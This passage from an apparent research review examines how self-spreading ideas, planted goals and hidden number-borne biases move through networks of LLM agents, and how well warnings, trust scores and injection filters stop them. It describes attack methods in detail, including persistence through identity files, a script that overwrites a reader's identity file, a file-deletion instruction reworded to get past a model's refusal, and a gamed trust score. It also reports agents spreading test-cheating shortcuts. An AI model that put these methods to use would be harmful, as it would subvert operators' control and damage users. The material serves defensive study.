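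However, the agents chose where to save the idea, and an agent that kept it out of its identity file may have been less convinced to begin with. Placing the same text in randomly chosen files would show how much the location itself matters.

A simple calculation shows why these rates matter. If an infected agent converts a new agent with probability p in each conversation, and has c such conversations, it converts

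c × p

others on average. The idea spreads exponentially while this is above 1, so c has to exceed 1/p. At 55%, two conversations are enough. At 17%, it takes six.

An agent may also be less critical of a plan that seems to come from its own past. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents a fabricated record of forbidden work in progress and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents carried out prohibited actions in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rates were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same harm directly. The comparison is loose because a note in an identity file isn't a record of half-finished work, and the experiment did not test whether the behaviour would spread.

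*AgentWorm* (2026) describes similar persistence in an attack on OpenClaw itself, in which an altered configuration file carried the infection across restarts with five different models. The defences in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) include sealing the files that have the most authority over an agent and keeping free-form summaries out of its trusted memory. The table gives some reason to expect sealing to help, since an infected agent could then save the idea only in ordinary files. However, agents that now use the identity file might be more persistent than the 12% that didn't.

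### Resetting the agents may not end an outbreak

An agent whose own files are sealed can still spread an idea through the documents it writes for other people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this route with personal assistants that had private memories and no way to message each other. Their users exchanged ordinary reports and notes, one of which contained a planted goal with instructions to remember it and include it in later documents.

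The goal reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of Vaid's experiments, and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This spread depended on both persuasion and an outside service that the attacker ran. Infected assistants sent their documents to the service, which restored the full planted text each time. When assistants had to reproduce the text from memory, it degraded with every hop.

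Clearing an assistant's memory removes the goal only until the assistant reads another infected document. In one simulation of 30 assistants, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a similar problem in agent networks, where an operator might have to reset most of the infected agents at once to keep the idea from returning.

Checking what goes into memory looks more promising. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an ordinary classifier to detect instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory in the paper's main test, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Such a check depends on the planted text reading like an instruction.

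### The content changes while the spread continues

For the ideological causes, Papadopoulos and colleagues separately tracked, over ten hops, whether each agent's files would lead it to pass something on and whether the agent still held the original belief. They tested for the belief with questions designed to reveal it. With some ideas, the infection rate stayed steady while the belief faded.

A message about the moral standing and rights of AI became a custom of treating the next agent as real, with no mention of rights. Another began as the claim that agents run on American technology and have their autonomy only because of it. Several hops later, it was about depending on a common type of processor and operating system. An argument that AI is superior was reduced to keeping a framework running until humans gave further orders.

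The drift had two main causes. Agents often avoided overwriting their default identity file, so the new idea merged with the helpful character the file described. They also paraphrased the message and tended to make it more acceptable. Ideas that kept their content over many hops usually included a request to copy at least part of the text word for word.

The goals planted in shared documents changed in the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants kept the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it, because assistants often reworded them. Part of this contrast probably comes from the design of the chain, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues dropped any agent whose files wouldn't lead it to spread something. Every surviving version was therefore one that agents would pass on, whatever it was about.

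The same selection can make an idea spread better. When the researchers ran the four actions for 20 hops, two stayed mostly intact and two accumulated changes. Some of the altered versions infected more agents in a single hop than the originals. One late version of the cryptocurrency advert encouraged agents to rewrite it or drop it. The researchers had removed every file except the identity file between sessions, so these runs show that an idea can improve by selection, but give little evidence of how fast this would happen in ordinary use.

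This drift limits what an attacker can achieve. Someone who wants to turn a company's agents against a particular project gains little if the message is about processor types five hops later. The drift also makes defense harder, because a search for the original idea would miss versions that no longer contain it.

### Harmful ideas spread less, if the agent recognises them

Harmful causes generally spread less well than benign ones. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in either setting. But the same model passed on the instruction to delete a user's files once the researchers found a way to present it as helpful. Recognizing the harm seems to protect an agent here, but a change of wording can prevent that recognition.

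Many of the ideas were written in the same odd style, with frequent references to resonance, nodes, consciousness and the survival of memory. The language model that wrote them used this style from the start, so the style probably didn't emerge because it helped the ideas spread. Removing it weakened the harmful ideologies most, perhaps because it had made them seem less objectionable. But some ideas spread well without the style, so a filter trained on it would miss them.

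More capable models were often more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the actions, even when the researchers put them in its own identity file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less when its identity file was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the actions as the much smaller Haiku.

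The researchers had developed their ideas on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, however, so a low rate in another model may partly mean that nobody had tailored an idea to it. The work on shared documents suggests that tailoring matters. That team needed 4,002 test runs to find an attack that spread reliably through GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage.

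### Busy agents and sceptical readers

Agents with no task and no defined identity were the easiest to infect. When the researchers gave agents coding tasks, the idea spread more slowly, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and didn't mention it. This protection was rather accidental, and the agents in the coding team had tasks too. Giving an agent a strong personality didn't protect it either, as one that spoke like a pirate accepted an idea while staying in character.

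Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were talking over a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and tried to spread ideas through its posts. Some posts infected the agents that read them, but those agents then wrote vaguer posts, which infected no one else. The only partial success came from an installation script that did the copying itself, by overwriting the reader's identity file once the reader decided to run it.

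The researchers then examined 1.4 million posts from Moltbook itself, up to 18 March 2026. They excluded about half, which belonged to one spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 apparent attempts to start a self-spreading idea, by about 400 authors. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts. The most prominent attempt relied on seven bots posting in coordination, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. A mock religion called Crustafarianism attracted more independent activity, but it was also popular with people, who may have steered their agents towards it.

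This is good evidence against a large, open outbreak on Moltbook during those months. The search began with requests to repeat or save something, so it would have missed ideas that spread without such a request. The data also predate the message boards that OpenAI's agents used later in the year. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research that found about 1,200 participants on the board linked to the Hugging Face break-in. This shows large-scale coordination, but not necessarily persuasion, and it isn't known how so many agents found the board.

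### A short warning and its limits

The most effective defence was a paragraph at the end of the identity file. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With this warning in place, none of the four actions spread. In many conversations, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to delete the idea from its files.

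Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to beat the warning with more than 150 new versions of the actions. None got past the first hop. The most successful version used much vaguer language about passing the idea on, and it infected the first receiver about 5% of the time. They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 150 versions is few compared with the thousands of runs that GPT-5.6 Luna required. Still, the warning is hard for an attacker to evade because every idea that spread well contained an explicit request to spread it, and the warning describes such requests, much as honest teammates' warnings about cheating named the faulty test.

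The experiment measured how well the warning stopped infections, but not whether it also made agents refuse legitimate requests. Agents often have good reasons to ask each other to do something and pass the request on. An earlier experiment by Peigné and colleagues, described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), did check for this. Seven agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory in which a malicious prompt could cause an explosion. The researchers gave each agent a false memory of having safely refused such a prompt. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, or to 90.0% if the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. The agents accepted harmless but unusual requests about as often as before, in roughly 87% of cases.

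Both defences depend on the agent recognising what it receives, but when a bias spreads through unrelated words, the agent may have nothing to recognise. No published experiment seems to have tested a warning against this kind of spread, so we can only infer whether one would help.

A warning might have helped in the lion experiment, where the agents openly urged one another to promote the number. A warned agent could have refused to repeat the number even if it knew nothing about lions, which would have protected the agents after it. But refusing might not have protected the agent itself, because it would already have read the number.

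A warning to guard against hidden influences would probably help little if the number appeared in an invoice and nobody asked the agent to do anything with it. The agent would have many numbers in its context, and the warning wouldn't help it work out which to distrust.

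## How far a trait travels through a network

The bias towards lions weakened as it moved along the chain of six agents, but the cryptocurrency advert infected new agents at about the same rate however far it had spread. A trait that weakens at each step can affect only agents near its source, while one that each agent passes on at full strength could in principle spread through a network of any size.

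### A signal that fades

Suppose that each hop passes on a fixed share *a* of an effect. If the effect has strength *s* at the first agent to receive it, its strength after *n* more hops is

s · aⁿ

which shrinks towards zero whenever *a* is below 1. A convenient measure of strength is the logarithm of the fold-increase over random numbers, because it is zero when there is no effect.

Weckbecker and colleagues did not fit this model, but the calculation here applies it to their published averages. Agent 1 named lions 6.3 times as often as after random numbers, and Agent 5 named them 2.1 times as often. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.84 and 0.74, so on a log scale the effect fell to 40% of its starting strength over four hops, losing about a fifth per hop, or half every three hops. If the trend continued, Agent 10 would name lions about 1.3 times as often as after random numbers.

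The same calculation gives a similar rate for most of the other animals, with *a* between 0.76 and 0.84 for seven of the ten. The orangutan and koala effects faded faster, with *a* just under 0.6, and the penguin effect was no longer measurable at Agent 5. The formula is only a rough summary, because individual hops were much less regular. The lion effect lost 13%, 26% and 42% over three successive hops and then rose slightly.

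It also doesn't explain why the effect fades. The number probably stayed in the messages but became a less prominent part of them. The effect could also fade if some agents dropped the number, since that would protect every agent after them. But to match the lion averages, about a third of the conversations that still contained the number would have to lose it at each hop, and Weckbecker and colleagues rarely saw agents leave it out.

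### An infection that each host renews

An agent that had copied the advert into its identity file began its next conversation with the whole text in its context, just as the first agent had. At the 55% transmission rate that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, two contacts per host are just enough for such an infection to grow.

Growth with two contacts is precarious, though. The table below is again calculated from the published rate, not measured in an experiment. It assumes that every contact is with a fresh agent and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

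| Contacts per infected agent | Average number converted | Average new infections in the tenth generation | Chance that the outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 150 | 15% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 2,656 | 5% |

When each agent has two contacts, the first agent converts no one in a fifth of cases, and many other outbreaks end within a few generations. Going from two contacts to three makes far more difference than you would expect from the threshold alone. An operator who can't make agents less susceptible might therefore gain a lot by limiting how many other agents each one talks to.

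The first row describes a chain, where each agent has only one new contact. The infection reaches the fifth agent about 5% of the time, so an average over many chains would fall with distance, much as the lion averages did. But in individual runs, a fading signal would leave every agent slightly changed, while an infection would leave some agents fully converted and the rest untouched. Measurements of spread in a real network should therefore include separate runs as well as the average.

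Both models leave out that a team of six quickly runs out of fresh agents, that the content can change as agents rewrite it, and that a warned agent may persuade an infected one to delete it. They also don't cover an agent that hears the same thing from several colleagues, or one that has to weigh conflicting messages.

### The agent that never changes its mind

Abedini and colleagues studied that weighing with a model of human opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each agent *i* has a belief *bᵢ*, which divides its confidence among the possible answers to a question. After each round of discussion, the belief becomes

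bᵢ(t+1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here *sᵢ* is the agent's opinion before the discussion, and γ is the weight it gives that opinion. A share α of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest goes to its colleagues' beliefs. The weights *wᵢⱼ*, which add up to 1, determine how much each colleague's belief counts.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0 and α = ½ has only one colleague, which is certain of a wrong answer and never changes its opinion. The agent's confidence in that answer rises from 0 to 50%, then to 75%, 87.5% and so on towards certainty. The colleague doesn't need better arguments or a good reputation, because each round moves the agent closer to the colleague's fixed opinion. In a larger group this takes longer, but all the other agents still end up with the stubborn agent's opinion if they are open to persuasion and messages can reach every one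 of them.

Agents that keep some attachment to their first opinion settle on a compromise instead. The attacker's share of that compromise depends on its position in the network. For six agents that divide their attention equally, the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, with γ = 1/9 and α = ½, give the attacker 83% of the final group opinion at the centre of a star, 54% in a fully connected group and 40% at the edge of a star. An equal share would be 17%. As more agents join, the attacker's share approaches zero in a fully connected group or at the edge of a star. At the centre of a star it never falls below 80%, because the other agents hear only from the attacker.

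The researchers tested these predictions on six language models, with 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. They gave the attacker a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds. On questions that the group got right without an attacker, they counted how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

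So the order matched the theory. The equation also fitted how the discussions unfolded, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. That test was fairly easy, because beliefs had usually settled by then, and a forecast of no further change might also have done well.

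### Giving agents a trust score

According to the equation, a group can protect itself by paying less attention to the attacker. Making every agent more stubborn also helps, but agents that won't change their minds are little use in a discussion. Abedini and colleagues therefore had the system's owner score each agent on questions with known answers. The agents saw these scores beside each other's messages and were told to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

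The owner could set the scores once, from ten warm-up questions, or keep updating them using a random fifth of the later questions. The researchers also tested an attacker that recognised the warm-up questions and answered them correctly. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
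| None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up questions | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Warm-up questions, attacker prepared | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Both, attacker prepared | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The defence worked well against an unprepared attacker, except with MiniMax, where random checks alone made matters worse. Fixed scores were disastrous against a prepared attacker, because the agents were told to believe whoever had earned the highest score. Adding random checks undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued checks eventually catch such an attacker. Their figures support the more cautious conclusion that a trust score is dangerous unless the owner keeps testing it and the attacker can't tell which questions are tests.

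The scores also measure only whether an agent's first answers are correct. An agent that answers every question correctly but keeps mentioning a number would therefore earn full trust, and its messages would get more attention.

### How many colleagues it takes

Agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen model shift their opinions a little with every message. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a more abrupt change. They told a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers increased. It was low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off near the top.

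The number of peers at which the probability rose steeply varied widely. Three peers described as experts were enough to bring the probability of accepting a plausible temperature to 50%, while it took more than nine described as unreliable. Agents with a credulous personality accepted even implausible claims after one endorsement, and those with a hardened personality never accepted any. A Mistral model showed the same general pattern and needed about two peers for a plausible claim and ten for an implausible one.

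A curve like this makes a group's outcome hard to predict from a single trial. When Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 such agents, some claims reached nearly all of them in one run and only a few in the next, under identical conditions. This happened only near the tipping point, where a few early acceptances determined whether enough agents would pass the steep part of the curve.

Whether an agent accepts something depends on how many contacts it has, as well as the proportion of them that have accepted it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed Mistral agents a political post and asked whether they would share it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content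 mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared the post, agents passed on a post in favour of gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

This is a problem for the experiment with 30 agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the claim, then presented it as a number out of ten peers, however many neighbours the agent really had. If their models respond to the number of contacts as Baumann and Starnini's did, the simulation may have got the absolute amount of spread wrong. Its comparisons between networks are probably more reliable, because they applied the same conversion to both networks.

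Once they had measured the response with the right number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini could predict spread among 1,000 agents quite accurately, including the approximate tipping point, without running the language model again. Their agents saw only a post and a count, and had no memory. Agents that argue with each other or read each other's code would be much harder to measure this way.

### Whether tight groups help or hinder

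An agent's neighbours are mostly also neighbours of one another in a clustered network, but they seldom are in a random network. Clustering helps spread a belief that needs several endorsements, because several agents that already hold it can endorse it to the same neighbour. It hinders the spread of a belief that needs only one exposure, because many contacts reach agents that have already been exposed.

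The results of Banerjee and Moghaddas fit the first case. Their claims reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones with the same average number of links. They tested claims near the tipping point, where the layout can make the most difference. The gap was smaller for the Mistral model, with 83% in clustered networks and 65% in random ones.

Cheating may fit the second. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, it reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. I would expect a difference in that direction, because his smaller experiments had shown that one accepted cheat is often enough. But the experiment had little power to detect a difference of that size, and its cheats were not labelled. This evidence is too weak to justify breaking up tight teams or forming them. The better layout depends on how many exposures the trait needs to spread, which an operator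 would have to measure first.

### Why removal is harder than prevention

A belief that depends on several endorsements is also hard to dislodge. Suppose an agent accepts a claim once five of its ten peers do. Before the claim has spread, one determined believer raises the count only from zero to one, which is too few to persuade the agent. After everyone has accepted it, removing that believer still leaves nine, which is enough to sustain the belief. The group can therefore stay in either state under the same outside pressure, depending on its history, an effect called hysteresis.

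Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers to a group of agents and then removed them. Once the group had adopted a claim, it kept believing it even after the last permanent believer had gone. They also measured how likely an agent was to keep a belief depending on how many peers shared it. The least plausible claims were the hardest to establish but were then held almost as firmly as the others, so they showed the widest gap between the pressure needed to establish a claim and the pressure needed to keep it.

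This shows that a false belief can persist after an operator removes the compromised agent. It doesn't show how hard the belief would be to remove on purpose, because nobody in the experiment argued against it or presented evidence. The agents could keep or abandon the belief, and they had mainly their peers' agreement to base that decision on.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, did test active opposition, though on something much simpler than a belief. Pairs of agents scored points when both chose the same word from two options. After a population had settled on one word, the researchers added committed agents that always chose the other. They simulated 10,000 agents using tables of how four language models respond to recent successes and failures. An earlier study had extracted these tables and checked them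 against the models.

In the network with the most unequal numbers of links, committed agents placed at random typically had to make up 16% of the population to overturn the established word. They had to make up 35% when they occupied the least connected positions, but only 3% when they occupied the hubs. This is partly because hubs take part in far more conversations. If each link is equally likely to be used, agents in the best-connected group have over twelve times as many conversations as those in the least connected group.

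An operator could use the same leverage to repair a network by first replacing its best-connected agents with ones that hold firmly to the correct view. This may be harder than the experiment suggests, because an agent in the word game gains by switching once enough of its partners have switched. An agent that has learned a shortcut past a faulty test has no such reason to give it up.

### Sparse and dense networks

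Advice on how many links a network should have is confused, and *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker and colleagues) adds to the confusion by citing the same paper for opposite claims. In one passage, it cites *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that dense networks spread errors less. In another, it cites that paper and *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that sparse networks spread errors less.

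Shen and colleagues linked every pair of agents in a group of six GPT-3.5 agents, then removed links at random until only a chain remained. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer to questions that the group had answered correctly. The wrong answer overturned the group's decision most often in the fully connected network, and their measure of its influence was up to 19% lower in the chain. That measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the unadjusted gap was probably larger.

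But the chain also limited the spread of correct information. When the researchers gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had got wrong, that answer was least likely to change the group's result in a chain. The groups answered most accurately with a moderate number of links between agents.

Huang and colleagues found almost the reverse for chains. One faulty agent reduced performance by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where all agents talk to each other, and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. They tested six existing systems that also differed in roles, prompts and numbers of agents, and one of the flat systems had only two agents. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, so all the later work depended on it. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher-level agent in hierarchical systems, which could compare several attempts at the same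 task, and this has little to do with the number of links.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Fewer links limit how many agents a bad message can reach, but a pipeline with no alternative source of work is fragile at every point. A star has as few links as a chain, yet the attack by Abedini and colleagues succeeded far more often from its centre than from its edge. Density is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows where the compromised agent is.

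Tests of hubs so far cover open persuasion and shared conventions. Weckbecker and colleagues predicted that hubs would also be vulnerable to a bias carried by an unrelated number, but no experiment seems to have tested this. The fading model gives the prediction some support, because no agent in a star is more than two hops from any other, and at the rate found in the chain, two hops would leave most of the effect intact. However, a hub reads reports from every agent, and all that other text might weaken the effect of a number that one of them mentions.

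### Networks with more than one model

Most of these studies gave every agent in a group the same model, while a company may well combine several. An idea that spreads by persuasion stops at an agent whose model resists it. If an idea passes on 55% of the time and each host has three contacts, the renewal model predicts that it will stop growing once about 39% of agents are immune. With ten contacts, the share rises to 82%, so a few resistant agents would do little to stop the spread in a densely connected group. Both figures are calculations rather than measurements, and they assume that the immune agents are scattered at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to have more trouble keeping their content in a mixed population, but they did not test this.

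A bias carried by a number could pass through agents that it doesn't affect. Weckbecker and colleagues expect that only one model links the number to lions. If so, an agent on another model might still repeat the number, and the bias could reappear in the next agent that runs the original model. In a chain that alternates between two models, half of the agents would be unaffected but would still pass the number along.

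This affects where an operator should put the most resistant model. At the centre of a star network, it could stop an argument from reaching the other agents, since every message passes through it. It would protect them much less against a number it had good reason to copy from one report into the next.

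## Why checks on messages miss the spread

A resistant agent at the centre of a star network might copy a number from one report into the next because nothing about the number looks wrong. Most software that operators can place between agents would probably let the number through for the same reason. This software reads or rewrites each message without examining the agent that will receive it. It catches many explicit instructions, but less reliably than published scores suggest.

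### What each kind of check looks for

A keyword list compares the text with phrases or patterns common in attacks, such as a request to disregard earlier instructions, and blocks any match. It is fast and takes little compute, but an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a detection tool, reports results on three collections of attacks that were not used to design the tool. On subtle instructions hidden in other content, pattern matching scored at most about 35% to 45%.

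Some checks instead use a classifier trained on examples. For *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 20,000 texts, about half of which contained an injected instruction. The classifier scores the text an application is about to send to its model, usually the application's own instructions followed by outside data, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold the operator sets. The best version caught 94.8% of injections at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and 65.3% at one that wrongly flagged 0.1%.

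The stricter setting matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 messages out of 100,000 contain an injection. At the looser setting, the classifier catches about 95 of them but also flags 999 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. At the stricter setting, it catches 65 and wrongly flags 100. Both detection rates are also slightly too high, because Jacob and colleagues chose the settings on the same data they used to measure the results, which they say they should have avoided.

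Operators can combine several checks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that Meta uses in its own products. It includes a small classifier called Prompt Guard 2, a scanner for insecure code, and a way for developers to add their own checks, written as text patterns or as questions to a language model. Another component reads the receiving agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it, so it isn't a message-level defence.

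A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a message and answers a question about it. An operator can adapt it to a new threat by changing the question, without retraining it. The reviewer agent in Vaid's coding experiments was a judge.

A paraphraser rewrites every message, which should break any attack that depends on exact wording while keeping the content that the next agent needs. Because it doesn't classify messages, it has no detection rate, and the only way to find out whether it works is to measure the behavior of the agent that reads the rewritten message.

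### Results on the attacks they were built for

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared 15 classifiers and two judges on three benchmarks. The first two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, imitate what an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries, bank transactions and product records. The third, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice. The judges were given the user's request and decided whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something else. The table shows how many injections some of these checks caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

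| Check | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Judge running on Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge running on Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

The best classifiers are useful, but a high score on one benchmark is a poor guide to the next. PIGuard led on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on full texts in that style. Its training data also contained most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the instructions that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. It seems to have learned to recognize suspicious-looking documents more than the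 attacks themselves.

Liu points out that these figures are also upper limits, because the attacks came from published collections and nobody had adapted them to evade a particular detector.

False alarms varied just as much. At its default setting, one older classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Since an agent reads several outputs per task, this would have interrupted 69% of tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a team of agents that handles 100 harmless messages in a project has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

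None of these tests used messages between agents, where the problem may be harder. Calendar entries don't normally contain instructions, so an instruction in one is suspicious. But a lead agent's messages to a subagent are mostly instructions. A classifier trained to flag instructions might block much of the agents' normal work unless its developers also train it on what agents usually ask of each other.

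Some BIPIA injections explicitly ask the model to perform a harmless task that has nothing to do with the user's request. Apart from PIGuard, the best check caught 39% of these injections, and every other check caught 20% or less. Checks may have even more trouble with a message that affects its reader through an unrelated number, because it contains no request to detect.

### The argument against filtering

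The case against filters, as it applies to unrelated words, rests on four premises:

1. A filter computes a score f(m) from the message m and blocks the message if the score is too high.
2. The harm is a change in the receiving agent.
3. The filter looks in the message for the trait, or for an instruction to adopt it.
4. A message that works through unrelated words contains neither.

The second premise is easier to use as a formula. For a receiver r, the harm is

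H(m, r) = P(trait | m, r) − P(trait | m₀, r)

where m₀ is a neutral message and r stands for everything that determines how the agent responds, including its model, its instructions and the rest of its context.

Suppose m is an invoice whose reference number shifts the receiver's behaviour, and m₀ is the same invoice with a number that has no effect. A filter that scores invoices by their meaning has no basis for scoring one higher than the other. If both kinds of invoice have the same distribution of scores, the filter blocks the same share of each at any threshold. A filter that stops 1% of harmless invoices will stop 1% of the harmful ones, and to stop 90% of the harmful ones, it has to stop 90% of all invoices. A filter that reads meaning more accurately would do no better, because nothing in the invoice's meaning relates to the trait.

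The formula also shows that the same message can be harmful to one agent and harmless to another. In Vaid's experiments, a record containing an accepted cheat nearly always led gpt-5.6-luna to cheat, but never led Claude Opus 5.5 to do so. A filter that reads only the record has to treat it the same way for both models. Nobody needs the cheat, so the operator can safely block it for everyone. But the team may need an invoice number, and a filter that blocks it everywhere would also withhold it from agents that the number doesn't affect.

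The third premise is the weak point of the argument, because a filter doesn't have to read for meaning. An operator who knows which model the agents run on could test numbers on that model, as Weckbecker and colleagues did to find their carriers, and block the ones with the strongest effects. This would be an ordinary keyword filter that checks only the message. But it would be rather clumsy, because listing ten numbers for each of the ten animals in that study could block up to 100 of the 1,000 three-digit numbers, and the operator would have to redo the list for every new trait or model.

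By this argument, a check on messages can identify a harmful one only if it uses information about the receiver, which filters built to find malicious content don't have. The argument doesn't rule out a check that uses this information.

### Checks that don't read for meaning

Weckbecker and colleagues state that their attack evades paraphrasers and filters such as LlamaFirewall and PromptShield, but they ran neither kind of defense. They base this claim on the design of the attack, in which no message names the target animal and each agent writes its own message to the next. They also mention early small-scale tests in which the effect seemed to persist when the wording changed, but they give no figures.

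Some fairly simple checks might have stopped this attack. The agents kept praising the same number, so a program that counts how often unusual words or numbers recur across a team could have flagged the conversation without knowing how the number related to lions. It would also flag project names, error codes and anything else a team has good reason to repeat. An operator would have to compare how often each word or number appears with what the task requires, and nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

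A judge could also remove content that has nothing to do with the task. Talk about a favourite number has no place in a code review, so this might protect the receiver even if the judge didn't recognise the number as dangerous. The results would depend heavily on the question the judge is given. Liu's judges were told to look for unrequested actions, and the one running on Qwen2.5 caught 69% of one group of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so it's unclear how much a better question would help. This check would still leave the invoice number in place, because the number belongs there.

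Restricting the message format limits what an attacker can send. If a reviewer agent can only send "approve", "reject" or "unsure", the operator can test all three messages on the receiver beforehand. However, a reviewer that can't explain a rejection is much less useful. A compromised reviewer could no longer do harm by adding a number to its message, but it could still do harm by approving bad work.

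A message format that looks strict can still allow many variations. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested a block of technical metadata with 12 fields, each with six possible values. The metadata was irrelevant to the question that followed, which asked the model to choose between two numbers. By changing only the metadata values, they took Qwen3-14B from almost never choosing one of the numbers to almost always choosing it. The fields allow more than two billion combinations, too many to test one by one. Software that passes messages between agents often attaches metadata of this kind. Removing the fields that the receiver doesn't need is a simple precaution, and it doesn't require judging which values are suspicious.

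Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that real safety guarantees may eventually require agents to communicate in a formal or semi-formal language. Their metadata result shows that structure alone wouldn't be enough. The language would also have to limit choices that don't affect the meaning.

### What a paraphraser could remove

Paraphrasing a message should remove much of the carrier if the carrier is a particular combination of phrases. But if the carrier is the number on an invoice, a faithful paraphrase has to keep it, because changing the number would make the message refer to a different invoice.

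Boix-Adsera and Tessler's results allow a rough estimate for the second case. Across their experiments, the gap between the two most extreme prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. If the two extremes are equally far from the average, each is about five standard deviations away. A paraphraser that chose its phrases independently of the original would usually bring the message back to within one or two standard deviations of the average. Real paraphrasers keep some of the original wording, so the reduction would be smaller. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did not test this defence.

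One experiment changed only the text surrounding a list. It placed 1,000 random lists of ten animals in 16 wordings of the same prompt and asked two models to choose between two numbers. Each wording moved the answers up or down for all the lists together, but each animal's influence hardly changed. A paraphraser that keeps the items in a list would therefore also keep their effect.

Typing errors are easier to deal with. In another experiment by Boix-Adsera and Tessler, the choice of typing errors in an irrelevant story took Qwen3-8B's probability of answering "yes" to a moral question from about 0% to 97%. A spelling checker would remove most of those choices and, unlike a paraphraser, add few of its own. This is a form of canonicalising (converting equivalent texts into a single standard form), which the researchers list as a possible defence.

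Another proposal is to give the receiving agent several rewordings of a message and average its answers, so that accidental effects of wording would partly cancel out. But the agent would have to do its work several times, and averaging makes little sense when the output is a long report or a piece of code.

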